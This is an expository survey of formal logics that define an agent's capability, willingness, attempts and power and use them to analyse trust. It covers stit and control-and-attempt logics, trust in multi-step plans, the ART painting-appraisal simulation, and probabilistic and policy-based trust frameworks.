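In words, j is about to try to do α if and only if she has settled on trying. Present-directed intention is still Ch_j Does_j:α ⊤, the formula for occurrent willingness, but "can and prefers implies does" no longer has to be an axiom:

1. Suppose that j intends to do α. By the definition of Does, Ch_j (Tries_j:α ⊤ ∧ Pre(α)).
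2. Ch_j is a normal operator, so Ch_j Tries_j:α ⊤.
3. By the new axiom, Tries_j:α ⊤.
4. If Pre(α) is also true, then Does_j:α ⊤.

Without the precondition, the proof stops at the third line, and j tries and fails. The novice still hits the bullseye if Pre(hit) is true, so this precondition has to include whatever makes her particular throw succeed, which nobody could write down in advance. The logic works better for basic actions, which Lorini and colleagues describe as those an agent performs simply by trying, like raising an arm. Turning on a light is not basic, because it also relies on the electric circuit.

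The converse axiom, "does implies prefers", becomes weaker. An agent who does α has settled on trying to do α, but not necessarily on succeeding. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Brett promises Belton fifty dollars for trying to solve a chess problem within five minutes, whether or not he solves it. Belton intends to try without intending to solve the problem. A courier whose firm pays for every attempted delivery can likewise intend to try without intending to deliver, so a customer who knows only that the courier will try may still want to know whether he intends to deliver.

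Attempts can also have effects when they fail. If I point a gun at you and try to pull the trigger, I may scare you even if my hand is not free to pull it. To wound you, I need a free hand and a loaded gun. An agent can therefore have the power to bring about a result by *trying* to do α, even if she is incapable of doing α.

The logic keeps Cohen and Levesque's realism, which creates one difficulty. If a seller is sure that she is about to try to give in to a customer, she has settled on trying, so by the axiom she tries. Lorini and colleagues derive a stronger theorem, that an agent is about to try something if and only if she believes that she is.

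### Other accounts of trying

Holguín and Lederman argue that a person tries to do something if and only if they try to try to do it. If they are right, no one can try to try but fail to try, so adding another layer of attempts to the analysis would not reveal a new kind of failure.

Some logics treat trying as basic, but Broersen's *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* defines an attempt at a result as taking the option with the greatest chance of producing it. The novice who aims at the bullseye is then trying to hit it if no other throw would give her a better chance. Requiring only some chance of success would be too weak, because her throw would also count as an attempt to miss. But if the chances are objective, the stronger condition excludes people who try incompetently, such as a novice who doesn't know she would do better by aiming to the left. Whether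 she is trying has to depend on her own estimate of the chances, so Broersen uses subjective probabilities, which represent an agent's beliefs about what others are doing at the same time.

*A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) assumes that agents attempt only what they are capable of, and that an attempt fails only if another agent interferes. This suits an organisation that assigns tasks to competent members, but it would be a poor basis for defining willingness. If willing agents were those who try, the seller would count as unwilling because her burst pipe kept her from trying to send P.

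Keeping attempts independent of capability also makes them useful as evidence. Troquard's logic of evidence-based ability includes the principle that an agent's failed attempt to bring about φ counts against her ability to bring about φ. A refusal doesn't, so the principle separates failures from refusals in a seller's record.

### Control and attempt

The logic of intention and attempt still uses an operator for choice. In his minimal logic of trust, Herzig removes that operator from the definition of willingness and keeps only attempts. He starts from a simplified version of the logic in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022).

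The language has three kinds of atomic sentences:

- p, q, ...: ordinary facts, such as "the heating is on".
- c_j p: agent j controls p.
- t_j p: agent j attempts to change p.

The notion of control comes from a logic by van der Hoek and Wooldridge in which each agent can choose the truth values of certain variables. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) explains that they distinguished control from ability partly because nobody controls a tautology, though one could say that an agent has the ability to bring it about.

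A state is just a set of atoms, the ones that are true in it. Each state has exactly one successor, and three rules determine it:

1. A fact p changes its truth value if at least one agent both controls p and attempts to change it. Otherwise it stays as it is.
2. Control stays as it is.
3. An attempt to change p ends once p has changed, even if somebody else changed it. Otherwise it continues.

If two agents both control the heating and both try to switch it on, it comes on. Their attempts do not cancel out, as they would if each pressed the same toggle switch in turn. The third rule treats attempts as persistent goals in Cohen and Levesque's sense. (One of Herzig's printed axioms, Xt_j p ↔ t_j p ∧ ¬c_j p, conflicts with this rule, because it lets j's attempt continue after somebody else has changed p. The rule agrees with the 2022 paper, so the axiom should instead say that the attempt continues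 unless *some* agent controls p and attempts to change it.)

Two operators complete the language. Xφ means that φ is true in the successor state. □φ means that φ is true whatever the agents attempt. To evaluate □φ, we keep all facts and control atoms fixed and check every possible combination of attempts.

### The heating and the window

Two agents are in a room. Let h be "the heating is on" and w "the window is closed". At the start both are false, so the heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 controls the heating and attempts to change both things. Agent 2 controls the window and attempts nothing. The state is

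V = {c_1 h, c_2 w, t_1 h, t_1 w}

Only h has an agent who both controls it and attempts to change it, so only h changes. Agent 1's attempt on the heating has succeeded and ends, while the attempt on the window continues:

succ(V) = {h, c_1 h, c_2 w, t_1 w}

The heating is now on, the window is still open, and agent 1 is still trying to close it. This state then repeats forever because the only agent still attempting anything has no control.

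To find out what had to happen, we vary the attempts. Agent 1's attempts on the window and agent 2's attempts on the heating make no difference, which leaves four cases:

| Agent 1 attempts to change the heating | Agent 2 attempts to change the window | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Heating on, window open (actual) |
| Yes | Yes | Heating on, window closed |
| No | No | Heating off, window open |
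| No | Yes | Heating off, window closed |

The window stays open in the actual case, so X¬w is true. But it closes in two of the other cases, so □X¬w is false. If we delete c_2 w from V, nobody controls the window, so it stays open in all four cases and □X¬w is true.

Herzig prints the state once with c_2 w and once without. He lists □X¬w among the true formulas, which is correct only for the version without c_2 w. The examples below use the version with c_2 w.

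### Can, Will and Causes

In the 2008 logic an action was a name on an arrow. Here an action is a pair of sets of facts, act = ⟨act±, act=⟩. The first set contains the facts that the action changes, and the second contains the facts that it leaves unchanged. No fact may belong to both. The three notions are then:

Can(j, act) = j controls every fact in act± and in act=

Will(j, act) = j attempts to change every fact in act±, and attempts to change no fact in act=

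Causes(j, act, φ) = □((Can(j, act) ∧ Will(j, act)) → φ)

*Causes* plays the role of power. It means that if j can and will perform the action, φ is true whatever the other agents attempt.

Closing the window is the action ⟨{w}, ∅⟩. Agent 1 is willing to close it but not capable of doing so, since t_1 w is true and c_1 w is false. Agent 2 is capable but not willing. The definitions therefore allow capability and willingness to occur separately, which a buyer needs. Causes(2, ⟨{w}, ∅⟩, Xw) is true because the window closes in both cases where agent 2 attempts to change it.

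An example in the 2022 paper separates willingness from capability more vividly. Ulysses controls whether he is on the sirens' island, and the sirens control whether he attempts to go there. He has himself tied to the mast, which the model represents as his giving up control. One step later he is attempting to reach the island and cannot. (The model is kinder to him than Homer is, because he still controls whether he has control. If he tried to get it back, he would succeed.)

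Preference now appears only in the truster's goal. Herzig describes i's preferred courses of events by a formula Pref_i, instead of using an operator, and defines

Goal(i, φ) = B_i □(Pref_i → φ)

where B_i means "i believes that". Trust is still the conjunction of this goal with i's beliefs in Causes, Can and Will, but it no longer refers to what the trustee prefers.

Suppose that agent 1 knows the facts of the example and prefers a heated room with a closed window, so that Pref_1 is X(h ∧ w). Only the second row of the table satisfies this formula, and the window is closed there, so agent 1 has the goal Xw. Agent 1 also believes that agent 2 could close the window and would succeed, but that agent 2 is not about to try. Agent 1 therefore lacks the belief in Will that trust requires, so it does not trust agent 2 to close the window.

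Like the original definition of power, Causes is vacuously true for every φ if j cannot perform the action. This fault again does no harm inside trust, where i must also believe Can. The definition of a goal has a similar fault, but no extra condition makes it harmless. If we delete c_2 w, no row satisfies X(h ∧ w), so once agent 1 believes that nobody controls the window, agent 1 has every goal, including that the heating come on and that it stay off. Cohen and Levesque's operator excluded such contradictory goals by requiring at least one selected world.

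### Complexity

One reason for using so little machinery is computational. Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in a given state, and satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any state makes it true. In standard stit logic, satisfiability is NExpTime-complete for two or more agents even without operators for time, which means roughly that a program can solve it in exponential time if it may guess and then check its guess. Adding the operators "next" and "until" makes satisfiability 2ExpTime-complete. Model checking is generally unfeasible because the models are typically infinite.

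The logics of control and attempt replace the infinite tree with a finite set of atoms and use rules to generate the rest. Herzig and colleagues proved in 2022 that model checking in their logic is PSpace-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though checking can still take a long time in the worst case.

Every formula in the simplified logic is equivalent to a combination of atoms without X or □, so one could in principle translate everything into ordinary propositional logic, though the formulas would be longer. Herzig notes that □ works like a quantifier over attempts and takes this to indicate that satisfiability and model checking are PSpace-complete, but he gives no proof. He conjectures that the complexity of satisfiability stays the same when belief is added. It cannot be much lower, since the standard logic of belief for two or more agents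 is already PSpace-hard.

The logic with belief keeps the two layers apart, so agents can have beliefs about facts and attempts, but not goals about beliefs. For example, a buyer can have the goal of getting P, but not of knowing that P is on its way.

### Old cases under the new definition

(The verdicts in the rest of this section are new derivations from the definitions, except where they carry an author's name.)

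Replacing preference by attempt removes some of the difficulties. Attempts are atoms, so they are not closed under consequence. A seller who attempts to get P to i and knows that k will go without it need not be attempting to deprive k. There is also no principle linking an agent's attempts to her beliefs. A seller can therefore be certain that she is about to give in and then refuse, which the 2006 logic did not allow. But an agent can also be trying to close a window while believing that she is not trying to, which is hard to make sense of.

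Other difficulties remain. In this logic, a fact changes only if somebody who controls it attempts to change it. If j posts her keys by mistake and "the keys are in the post" is one of the facts, then either she or somebody else attempted to post them, so she still counts as willing. The link between willingness and action also holds by definition, because performing an action means controlling and attempting the right changes.

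### Eager, coerced and idle agents

In the 2022 paper's original version of the heating example, agent 1 has authority over agent 2. That paper's richer logic can express this by combining atoms, as in c_1 t_2 w, which means that agent 1 controls whether agent 2 attempts to change the window. At the start, agent 1 attempts to switch on the heating and to make agent 2 attempt to change the window. One step later, the heating is on and t_2 w is true. After another step, the window is closed.

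An agent 2 who loves a warm room might instead attempt to close the window without any order. Just before the window closes, the same atoms can be true in both stories, and Will(2, ⟨{w}, ∅⟩) is true in both. The stories differ in the previous state, which contained agent 1's order in only one of them. The minimal logic does not include orders, so it cannot describe the difference even in that state.

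Threats are harder to represent than orders because they work through what the victim wants, so Herzig and colleagues reintroduce preference. Their formula Rat_j describes when agent j acts rationally. Agent i influences j to bring about φ if i's present choice guarantees that j, if rational at the next step, will see to it that φ, although φ is still avoidable then. For example, if agent 2 wants to save energy and therefore prefers a closed window whenever the heating is on, agent 1 can get the window closed just by switching on the heating. The definition does not depend on whether j ends up better or worse off, so an extortionist and a paying customer both influence the seller to send P.

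An idle agent raises the opposite problem. Keeping the window open is the action ⟨∅, {w}⟩, and agent 2 is willing to perform it if t_2 w is false, even if agent 2 is asleep. Since nobody else controls the window, agent 2 also causes it to stay open, and anyone who wants fresh air can trust agent 2 to keep it open. In the 2022 paper, the absence of an attempt means that the agent is *indifferent* to the fact, not that it wants to maintain it, but the 2023 definition counts this indifference as willingness.

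Herzig had a good reason to include facts that an action leaves unchanged, because we often trust somebody not to do something. For example, he trusts the French contact-tracing app TousAntiCovid to refrain from revealing his position to the police. It may be enough that the app does not attempt to reveal it, but Can also requires the app to control whether the police learn his position. If he knew that the app had no access to his position, he could not trust it, in the defined sense, to refrain from revealing it. This is an odd result for a user choosing the safest app, even if one can accept it as a point about the word "refrain".

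The definition of distrust has a related weakness. Herzig describes distrust as the belief that the trustee will act in a way that is bad for the truster. In the formula, i has the goal φ and believes that j can perform the action, that the action would cause φ, and that j is not willing. Being unwilling to change a fact just means not attempting to change it, so i distrusts every capable seller who he believes has not yet started on his order.

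### One fact at a time

Agents in these logics act on single facts. In the 2022 logic, an agent sees to it that p or q is true only if she sees to it that p or sees to it that q. That seems to rule out a player who presses a button to get a card that is red or black, without ensuring either colour. We can represent her by choosing other variables. Let d be "the machine has dealt a card" and r "the card is red". If the player controls d and the machine controls r, she can ensure that the machine deals a card but can't ensure its colour. Under this restriction, we often have to choose the variables to suit the case, because the logic can't represent it otherwise.

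In this logic, control over one fact never depends on what happens to another. A seller who controls both "i has P" and "k has P" can therefore make both true at once, even if she has only one P. The logic can't represent two people carrying a piano that neither could lift alone, because a group brings about a fact only if one of its members does.

Capability and power also become difficult to separate. Suppose j controls "P has left the shop" but not "i has P". Even if the post is reliable, sending P does not cause i to have it in the next state, because that fact changes only if somebody who controls it attempts to change it. If we also give j control of "i has P" and include that change in the action, then an out-of-date address takes away her capability as well as her power.

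The 2022 logic can avoid this problem because j can give an order to a courier, k. Let p be "i has P". At the start, k controls p, while j controls whether k attempts to change p and is attempting to change that. After one step k is attempting to deliver the parcel, and after two steps i has it. If the couriers have no control over p because the roads are closed, j can still give the order, but k keeps trying and the parcel never arrives.

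## Applying the definitions to plans and working agents

Getting a product to a buyer usually takes several actions by more than one person. The seller j packs P, the courier k delivers it, and the buyer i has to decide whether to rely on the two of them together. In 2010, Bourdon and colleagues extended the definitions for single actions to plans of this kind, with online services in mind. A firm that builds a business process out of other firms' services has to call them in the right order, and it may trust a provider with some calls but not with those that reveal sensitive data. Methods for choosing services usually assumed a central authority that vouched for every provider, but such an authority may not exist or may be untrustworthy.

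### Sequences and conditionals

Bourdon and colleagues build plans from single actions in three ways:

- α; β: do α and then β.
- if ψ then α else β: do α if ψ is true, and β otherwise.
- while ψ do α: repeat α as long as ψ is true.

The definition of trust hardly changes. The buyer trusts the agents in a plan α to achieve φ if he has the goal φ and believes Cap(α), Will(α) and Power(α, φ). There is no separate place for the trustees, because the plan names everybody who acts in it. For a single action of j's, Cap and Will are still ¬After_j:α ⊥ and Ch_j Does_j:α ⊤. For a sequence they are

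Cap(α; β) = Cap(α) ∧ After_α Cap(β)

Will(α; β) = Will(α) ∧ After_α Will(β)

In words, the agents are capable of a sequence if they are capable of its first part and, after every possible performance of that part, capable of the second. The clause for willingness has the same form. For a conditional, only the branch that applies matters:

Cap(if ψ then α else β) = (ψ ∧ Cap(α)) ∨ (¬ψ ∧ Cap(β))

Will(if ψ then α else β) = (ψ ∧ Will(α)) ∨ (¬ψ ∧ Will(β))

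If k is to deliver by bicycle within the city and by van outside it, and i lives in the city, it makes no difference that the van is at the garage.

The definition of power becomes After_α Eventually φ. It adds "eventually" because a buyer does not care what packing achieves by itself, as long as he has P in the end.

Calling a plan executable whenever at least one possible performance of the whole plan exists would be simpler, but too permissive. Suppose that j's boxes are weak, so when she packs P the box either holds or bursts, and that k's van can take only sealed parcels. The whole plan has a possible performance, in which the box holds and k delivers it, but nobody can choose that the box will hold. The clause for sequences is more cautious and requires k to be capable of delivering after *every* possible packing. Since k is not, j and k together are not capable of the plan, even though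 j is capable of packing. Bourdon and colleagues make the same point with a plan in which nature picks one of two first steps, and only one of them allows the second step.

Now let j buy stronger boxes, so that they always hold. The buyer trusts j and k with the plan if he wants P and believes all of the following:

1. j can pack P.
2. After every possible packing, k can deliver it.
3. j intends to pack P.
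4. After every possible packing, k intends to deliver it.
5. After every possible packing and delivery, i eventually has P.

(The verdicts on the seller and the courier, here and below, are new derivations from the clauses.)

The clause for capability has the same form as KARO's optimistic rule, which counts a caged lion as able to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon. It avoids that result because Cap(α) already requires α to be possible. The clause for willingness does not require α to be possible. Suppose j intends to pack P but has not noticed that her shelf is empty. Since no packing is possible, "after every possible packing, k intends to deliver" is vacuously true, so j and k count as willing to carry out the plan even if k would refuse any parcel from j. As with the original definition of power, this causes no problem within the definition of trust.

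The fourth condition may also be too strict. Suppose j could pack P in a filthy box but never does, and k would refuse a filthy box. The condition fails, even though k will deliver the parcel that j actually hands him. Such caution makes sense for capability, because i has to allow for bad luck such as a burst box, but for willingness it would be enough if k came to intend the delivery after the packing that actually takes place.

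### Changing one's mind halfway

Suppose that j works alone. At nine o'clock she has settled on packing P and then cycling over to i with it. One might define her willingness as this present choice of the whole plan:

Ch_j Does_j:(pack; deliver) ⊤

The clause for sequences requires an agent to intend each step when she reaches it. At nine o'clock, j sincerely intends to pack the parcel and deliver it. By ten, when the parcel is ready, it will be raining and she will decide to stay in. She is not willing to carry out the sequence, because she will not intend to deliver after packing. Conversely, a seller who has not thought about delivery while she packs counts as willing if she will intend to deliver once the parcel is ready. A present intention to carry out the whole plan is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for willingness.

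The clause suits a buyer who wants to know whether P will arrive, but it fits ordinary speech less well. If i asks at nine whether j is willing to bring P round, j can honestly answer "yes", and most people would call that answer true. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals would bring the clause closer to ordinary speech. Rain makes the delivery unpleasant but not impossible, so a seller with a persistent goal would still go.

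The step-by-step clause has a further advantage when several agents share the work. The courier need not have heard of i's parcel yet; he only has to intend the delivery when his turn comes. A single intention to carry out the whole plan would have to belong to one agent, and it is hard to see which one, since k has no say in whether j packs.

### What follows from trust in a plan

Bourdon and colleagues list several theorems about trust in plans. If i trusts j to pack in order to get P, and believes that after the packing he will trust k to deliver in order to get P, then he trusts the sequence. If he trusts the sequence, he also trusts j to get P to him *by packing*, even though packing alone gets P to nobody. This is because the new definition of power only requires that i have P eventually, and i believes that k will do the rest. So j's power over the result can now depend on somebody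 else's cooperation.

Two of the theorems look doubtful. According to one, if i trusts the sequence, after the first part he either has dropped his goal or trusts the second part. But suppose i hears, while j is packing, that k's van has broken down. He still wants P but no longer trusts k to deliver it. The theorem can hold only if the logic rules out such news.

The other is an equivalence for conditionals, on which i trusts "if ψ then α else β" if and only if he believes that he trusts α if ψ is true and trusts β if it is not. Suppose the plan is that k, a courier, delivers P if the post is on strike, and that the post delivers it otherwise. k works only on strike days, and i does not know whether there is a strike today. By the definition, i trusts the plan, because in either case the assigned carrier is working. But he does not trust k to deliver, or the post, because either may not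 be working today. With KD45 for belief, he also believes that he trusts neither, so he does not believe that he trusts k if there is a strike. The equivalence therefore holds only from right to left.

Loops cause a different problem. Suppose the plan is "while there are orders left, pack and send one". To be capable of it, j must be able to pack and send a parcel whenever another round is due, and the orders must eventually run out. Here "eventually" refers to what actually happens. If a seller could fill all ten of her orders but never does, the orders never run out, so she counts as *incapable* of filling them. This treats a refusal as an inability, which a definition of capability was supposed to prevent. One could instead require only that some possible performance of the loop ends. The seller would then correctly count as capable, but this requirement is too weak for loops that depend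 on luck. A novice who plans to throw darts until she hits the bullseye would also count as capable, even though she might never hit it.

### Plans whose steps have only one outcome

Feuillade, Herzig and Seifeddine (2014), in *Trust-based Personal Information Management in SOA*, went back to definitions that treat the plan as a whole:

Cap(α) = ¬After_α ⊥

Will(α) = ¬After_α ⊥ → Does_α ⊤

Power(α, φ) = After_α φ

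SOA stands for service-oriented architecture, a way of building programs out of separate online services. In their logic, a simple action has only one outcome, which makes certain facts true and others false. The logic has no weak boxes. If it is possible to perform the whole plan, each step is possible when its turn comes, so the simple definition of capability gives the same results as the recursive one.

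Their definition of willingness is that if the plan is executable, it is going to happen, with no reference to anyone's state of mind. They point out that this is weaker than willingness in the ordinary sense, because it is vacuously true of a plan that nobody can carry out. It also depends only on what actually happens, so a seller who will change her mind at ten o'clock fails this test too, while a courier passes it even if he would refuse a box he will never see. Together, the conditions reduce to a belief that the plan is going to happen and that φ is among its effects, which parallels the short definition of trust for single actions.

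Separate notions are useful when a program has to explain why it does not trust a plan, and Feuillade and colleagues describe a module for this purpose. In their example, Bob wants Alice's CV, with her name, a proof of her level of English and a certified letter from her former employer, Mr Duval. He also wants to remain anonymous. He has three options:

- Alice offers her own copy, but the letter in it is not certified.
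- Bob can assemble a CV from several sources, but Mr Duval gives out his letter only to people who identify themselves.
- A commercial provider offers everything Bob wants for ten euros.

The module rejects the first two options, with reasons, and recommends the third with a note about the fee. Bob may then decide that he does not mind Mr Duval knowing his name. In both rejected plans, power is missing. The services would run, but the result would not be what Bob asked for. The example therefore illustrates an explanation for only one of the three notions, and it is a worked case rather than a trial with users.

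### Appraising paintings

A program that has to choose a partner must estimate other agents' capability and willingness. Definitions alone aren't enough, because the program can't look these up in a model. Hübner and colleagues tried this in 2009 in ART, a simulation that researchers use as a common test for models of trust. Agents compete at appraising paintings for simulated clients, and each agent knows paintings from some eras better than others. No agent can appraise all its own paintings, so it has to ask other agents for opinions, and they may lie. Accurate appraisers get more clients in the next round and earn more money.

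Hübner and colleagues wrote their agent in Jason, a programming language for agents with beliefs, goals and intentions. The agent used their short definition of trust, which requires a goal and two beliefs. Given the goal of appraising a painting well, it trusted a partner j if it believed that

- j would act, which it inferred if it had asked j for opinions before and j had answered more than 90 per cent of the requests;
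- j had the power to help, which it inferred if it took j to be sincere and j's "image" for the painting's era was above 0.5.

The image is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. After each round in which j gives an opinion, the image becomes the average of its old value and a reward, which is 1 minus j's average relative error. Suppose j values a painting worth 100 at 80. The error is 0.2, the reward is 0.8, and the image rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If j is wrong by 90 per cent in the next round, the reward is 0.1 and the image falls to 0.375, so the agent no longer trusts j with paintings of that era. An error of more than ten times the real value marks j as insincere.

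The agent also had to rank the partners it trusted. It used the response rate as the strength of the first belief, the image as the strength of the second, and the smaller of the two as the strength of its trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone had multiplied such numbers. Neither the minimum nor the product shows which belief is weaker. Taking the minimum follows from the logic of graded belief that Hübner and colleagues adopted, but a response rate is a frequency, and two things can happen together less often than either happens alone. If each happens nine times out of ten, both may happen together only eight times out of ten.

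In a first experiment, the agent played against the four best entrants from the 2008 ART contest, one agent that always cheated and one that was always honest. Averaged over ten runs, it finished in the group in second place. Hübner and colleagues add that this result depended heavily on the thresholds and on how the agent inferred its beliefs, and that they had not tried to optimise either.

The second experiment is more relevant to the definitions. It compared four versions of the agent:

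| Version | Beliefs it needs before it trusts a partner |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | Power and action |
| Type 2 | Power |
| Type 3 | Action |
| Type 4 | None: it trusts everybody |

The other players were four honest agents, one cheat and two "lazy" agents, which claimed to be experts but gave no opinion when asked. Hübner and colleagues describe the lazy agents as having the power to give opinions but not the intention. Type 1 earned the most, again averaged over ten runs, and its choice of partners may explain why. From about the eighth round, when the agents had finished exploring, Type 1 rarely asked the lazy agents for anything, while Type 2 asked them as often as it asked the honest ones.

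This result is puzzling because a partner who never answers keeps the initial image of exactly 0.5, and the rule for power requires *more* than 0.5. By that rule, Type 2 should not have trusted the lazy agents either. The lazy agents may have answered occasionally, or the program may have picked them at random, as it generally did when it had too few trusted partners. The published rules are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

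### One number for two notions

Hübner and colleagues' experiment shows that, when some partners are lazy, an agent does better if it considers both power and whether the partner will act. This is narrower than their conclusion that an agent which considers goal, capability, power and intention does better than one which considers only some of them. No version of the agent considered capability and intention separately. The program inferred both from the response rate, as a comment in its code states: "capability and intention are based on the percentage of responses to requests".

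The logic justifies this because acting is equivalent to being both capable and willing. But a partner with a response rate of 50 per cent may be reluctant or overloaded, just as a seller's unsent parcels may reflect refusals or failures. The lazy agents lacked the intention only because their designers described them that way. Agents with broken connections would have produced the same record, and the program would have treated them the same way.

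In ART this does no harm, because the remedy for a partner who does not reply is always to ask somebody else, whatever the reason. To test whether the two notions need separate estimates, one would have to give the agent different remedies, such as paying a partner more or waiting a round before asking again. Paying more would help with a reluctant partner and waiting with an overloaded one, so an agent that could tell them apart should earn more than one that only counted replies. ART could not support this test in its existing form because, as Hübner and colleagues acknowledge, it has only one relevant type of action and forces agents to react to its fixed protocols.

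The simulation in *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* comes somewhat closer. It compares a truster that picks agents for tasks at random, a statistical truster that goes by past performance, and a cognitive truster that uses a model of the other agent's ability and motivation and of the effect of the environment. The cognitive truster does best in the experiments, which is evidence that the richer model helps. But it uses ability, motivation and environment all at once, so the comparison does not show how much it gains from keeping any two of them apart.

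Moving from the full logic to a program also limits what one can express. Rules in Jason have the form of Horn clauses, in which a set of conditions leads to one conclusion, and computers handle these efficiently. Nygren worked out a fragment of the 2010 trust logic that contains only Horn clauses and tried it on a case about an Internet forum with helpful users and trolls, but the fragment was too restrictive to express the whole case.

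### Legal and possible intentions

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, present a later logic that separates capability from willingness and adds probabilities. They wanted a program to be able to check claims about trust between people and robots, such as driverless cars. In their models, physical actions change the state of the world, and "cognitive" transitions change an agent's goals or intention. An agent has one intention at a time, and each intention comes with a strategy that sets the probability of each available action.

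At every point, the model specifies which intentions are *legal* for an agent, meaning that it is allowed to adopt them, and which are *possible*, meaning that there is some chance that it will adopt them, given what has happened so far. Every possible intention must be legal. Huang and colleagues then define two operators:

- C_j φ (capability): j has a legal intention such that φ would be true if she adopted it.
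- I_j φ (intention): φ would be true whichever of her possible intentions she adopted.

A game about investment illustrates the logic. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and he then either shares them equally or keeps everything. Bob may be an investor, who wants a good long-term relationship with Alice, or an opportunist. Suppose she has given him the money. An intention to share is legal for Bob in either case, so "C_Bob (Bob shares)" is true of both types. But the opportunist is certain to adopt the intention to keep the money, so "I_Bob (Bob shares)" is true only of the investor. The two types differ in willingness, and the operators express this correctly.

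The formula φ may contain a probability, which helps distinguish capability from lucky success. "She has a legal intention under which she hits the bullseye with a probability of at least 0.8" can be true of a champion and false of a novice. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but it is now explicit in the formula. C_j covers power as well as capability, since φ can be any result.

Like the conditional analysis, the definition of C_j equates what an agent can do with what would happen if it adopted some intention. The modeller has to decide which intentions are legal, which raises the same difficulty as deciding which actions are available. If Larry's phobia prevents him from ever intending to take a red candy, the modeller could classify that intention as illegal, which makes Larry incapable of taking one, or as legal but not possible, which makes him merely unwilling.

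Another consequence, less welcome for the buyer, is that I_j φ implies C_j φ, so nobody can be willing to bring about what she is incapable of bringing about. This follows because at any point at least one intention is possible for j, and every possible intention is legal. If φ is true whichever possible intention she adopts, it is therefore true for at least one legal intention. The seller with the burst pipe counts as unwilling because P does not go out.

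The logic also assumes that agents can distinguish any two states in which different actions are available to themselves or anyone else. If "send P" requires stock, j cannot have overlooked the damage, and even i knows that j has nothing to send. To describe the case, one has to use a vaguer action, such as "go to the shelf and send what is there", and treat its success as a matter of chance.

In this logic, trust is a matter of degree and comes in several kinds. Competence trust is a belief that the other agent is able to do the task, disposition trust that it is willing. Dependence is a belief that one needs the other agent, or would at least do better by relying on it. The probabilities behind these beliefs come from what Huang and colleagues call preference functions. These record how likely one agent thinks it is that another will adopt each goal or intention, and do not rank anything,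 despite the name.

No program can check every formula of the full logic, because intentions can depend on everything that has happened so far. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions of the logic for which a program can check every formula, in some cases efficiently.

### Trust as a condition for acting

In the Toulouse definitions, i's trust in j consists partly of beliefs about j's capability and willingness. *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni, 2026) reverses this dependence. It extends L-DINF, a logic for groups of agents with limited resources, so that what j can do and what she intends depend on how far others trust her.

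An evaluator gives each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high, and a policy authority sets thresholds for each action. The main definitions are then:

- j *can do* α if α is executable for her, her role permits it, and her trust level reaches the threshold for feasibility.
- j *prefers* α to degree d if the same three conditions hold and the model assigns α the number d for her.
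- j *intends* α if α is executable for her and her trust level reaches the threshold for intention.

A separate rule covers critical actions. The system lets j act alone if her trust level reaches a threshold for autonomy, blocks her if it is at or below a lower threshold, and delegates the action if it is in between.

Costantini and Pitoni apply this to a computer that an attacker has broken into. A junior analyst has a medium trust level, which is enough to count as being able to isolate the machine and intending to do so. But acting alone requires a very high level, so the system delegates the task. The analyst's team borrows a senior responder from another group, and the responder chooses to restrict the machine's network access, which serves the same purpose with less disruption. If the policy authority raised the blocking threshold from low to medium, the system would block the same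 analyst instead of delegating the task.

The separation of executability, role and trust is useful, because a seller may have P in stock and still lack a marketplace's permission to ship it. The definition of intention is harder to accept. It doesn't refer to the agent's mental state, so an agent with a sufficient trust level intends everything she is able to do. A trusted seller with one P would intend to send it to i, to send it to k and, if the thresholds allowed, to burn it. If the evaluator then lowered her trust level, she would lose all these intentions without reconsidering any of them. Costantini and Pitoni say that they treat intentions only at an abstract level, and their axiom is weaker, since it makes a high enough trust level necessary but not sufficient for intending an action. The formula is better read as a permission, "j may adopt the intention", than as an attitude.

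Delegation has a smaller flaw. One axiom implies that when one group lends an agent to another for an action, the agent can do that action. But the definition of lending requires only that the borrowing group trust the agent, whereas "can do" depends on the evaluator's trust. If the borrowing group and the evaluator disagree, the group can borrow an agent for an action that the agent, by definition, cannot do.

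These systems differ most in what they leave to the modeller or to the data. (SBTrust, with its default conditional, defines trust but none of the three notions in the table.)

| System | Capability | Power | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdon and colleagues | Defined, from possible performances | Defined, from possible performances | Defined, from choices at each step |
| Feuillade and colleagues | Defined, from possible performances | Defined, from possible performances | Replaced by "happens if it can" |
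| Hübner and colleagues' ART agent | Estimated from the response rate | Estimated from sincerity and past accuracy | Estimated from the same response rate |
| Huang and colleagues | Defined, but the legal intentions are assumed | Covered by the capability operator | Defined, but the chances of each intention are assumed |
| Costantini and Pitoni | Defined, but executability, role and trust level are assumed | No operator for the results of physical actions | Degrees of preference are assumed, and "intends" works as a permission |
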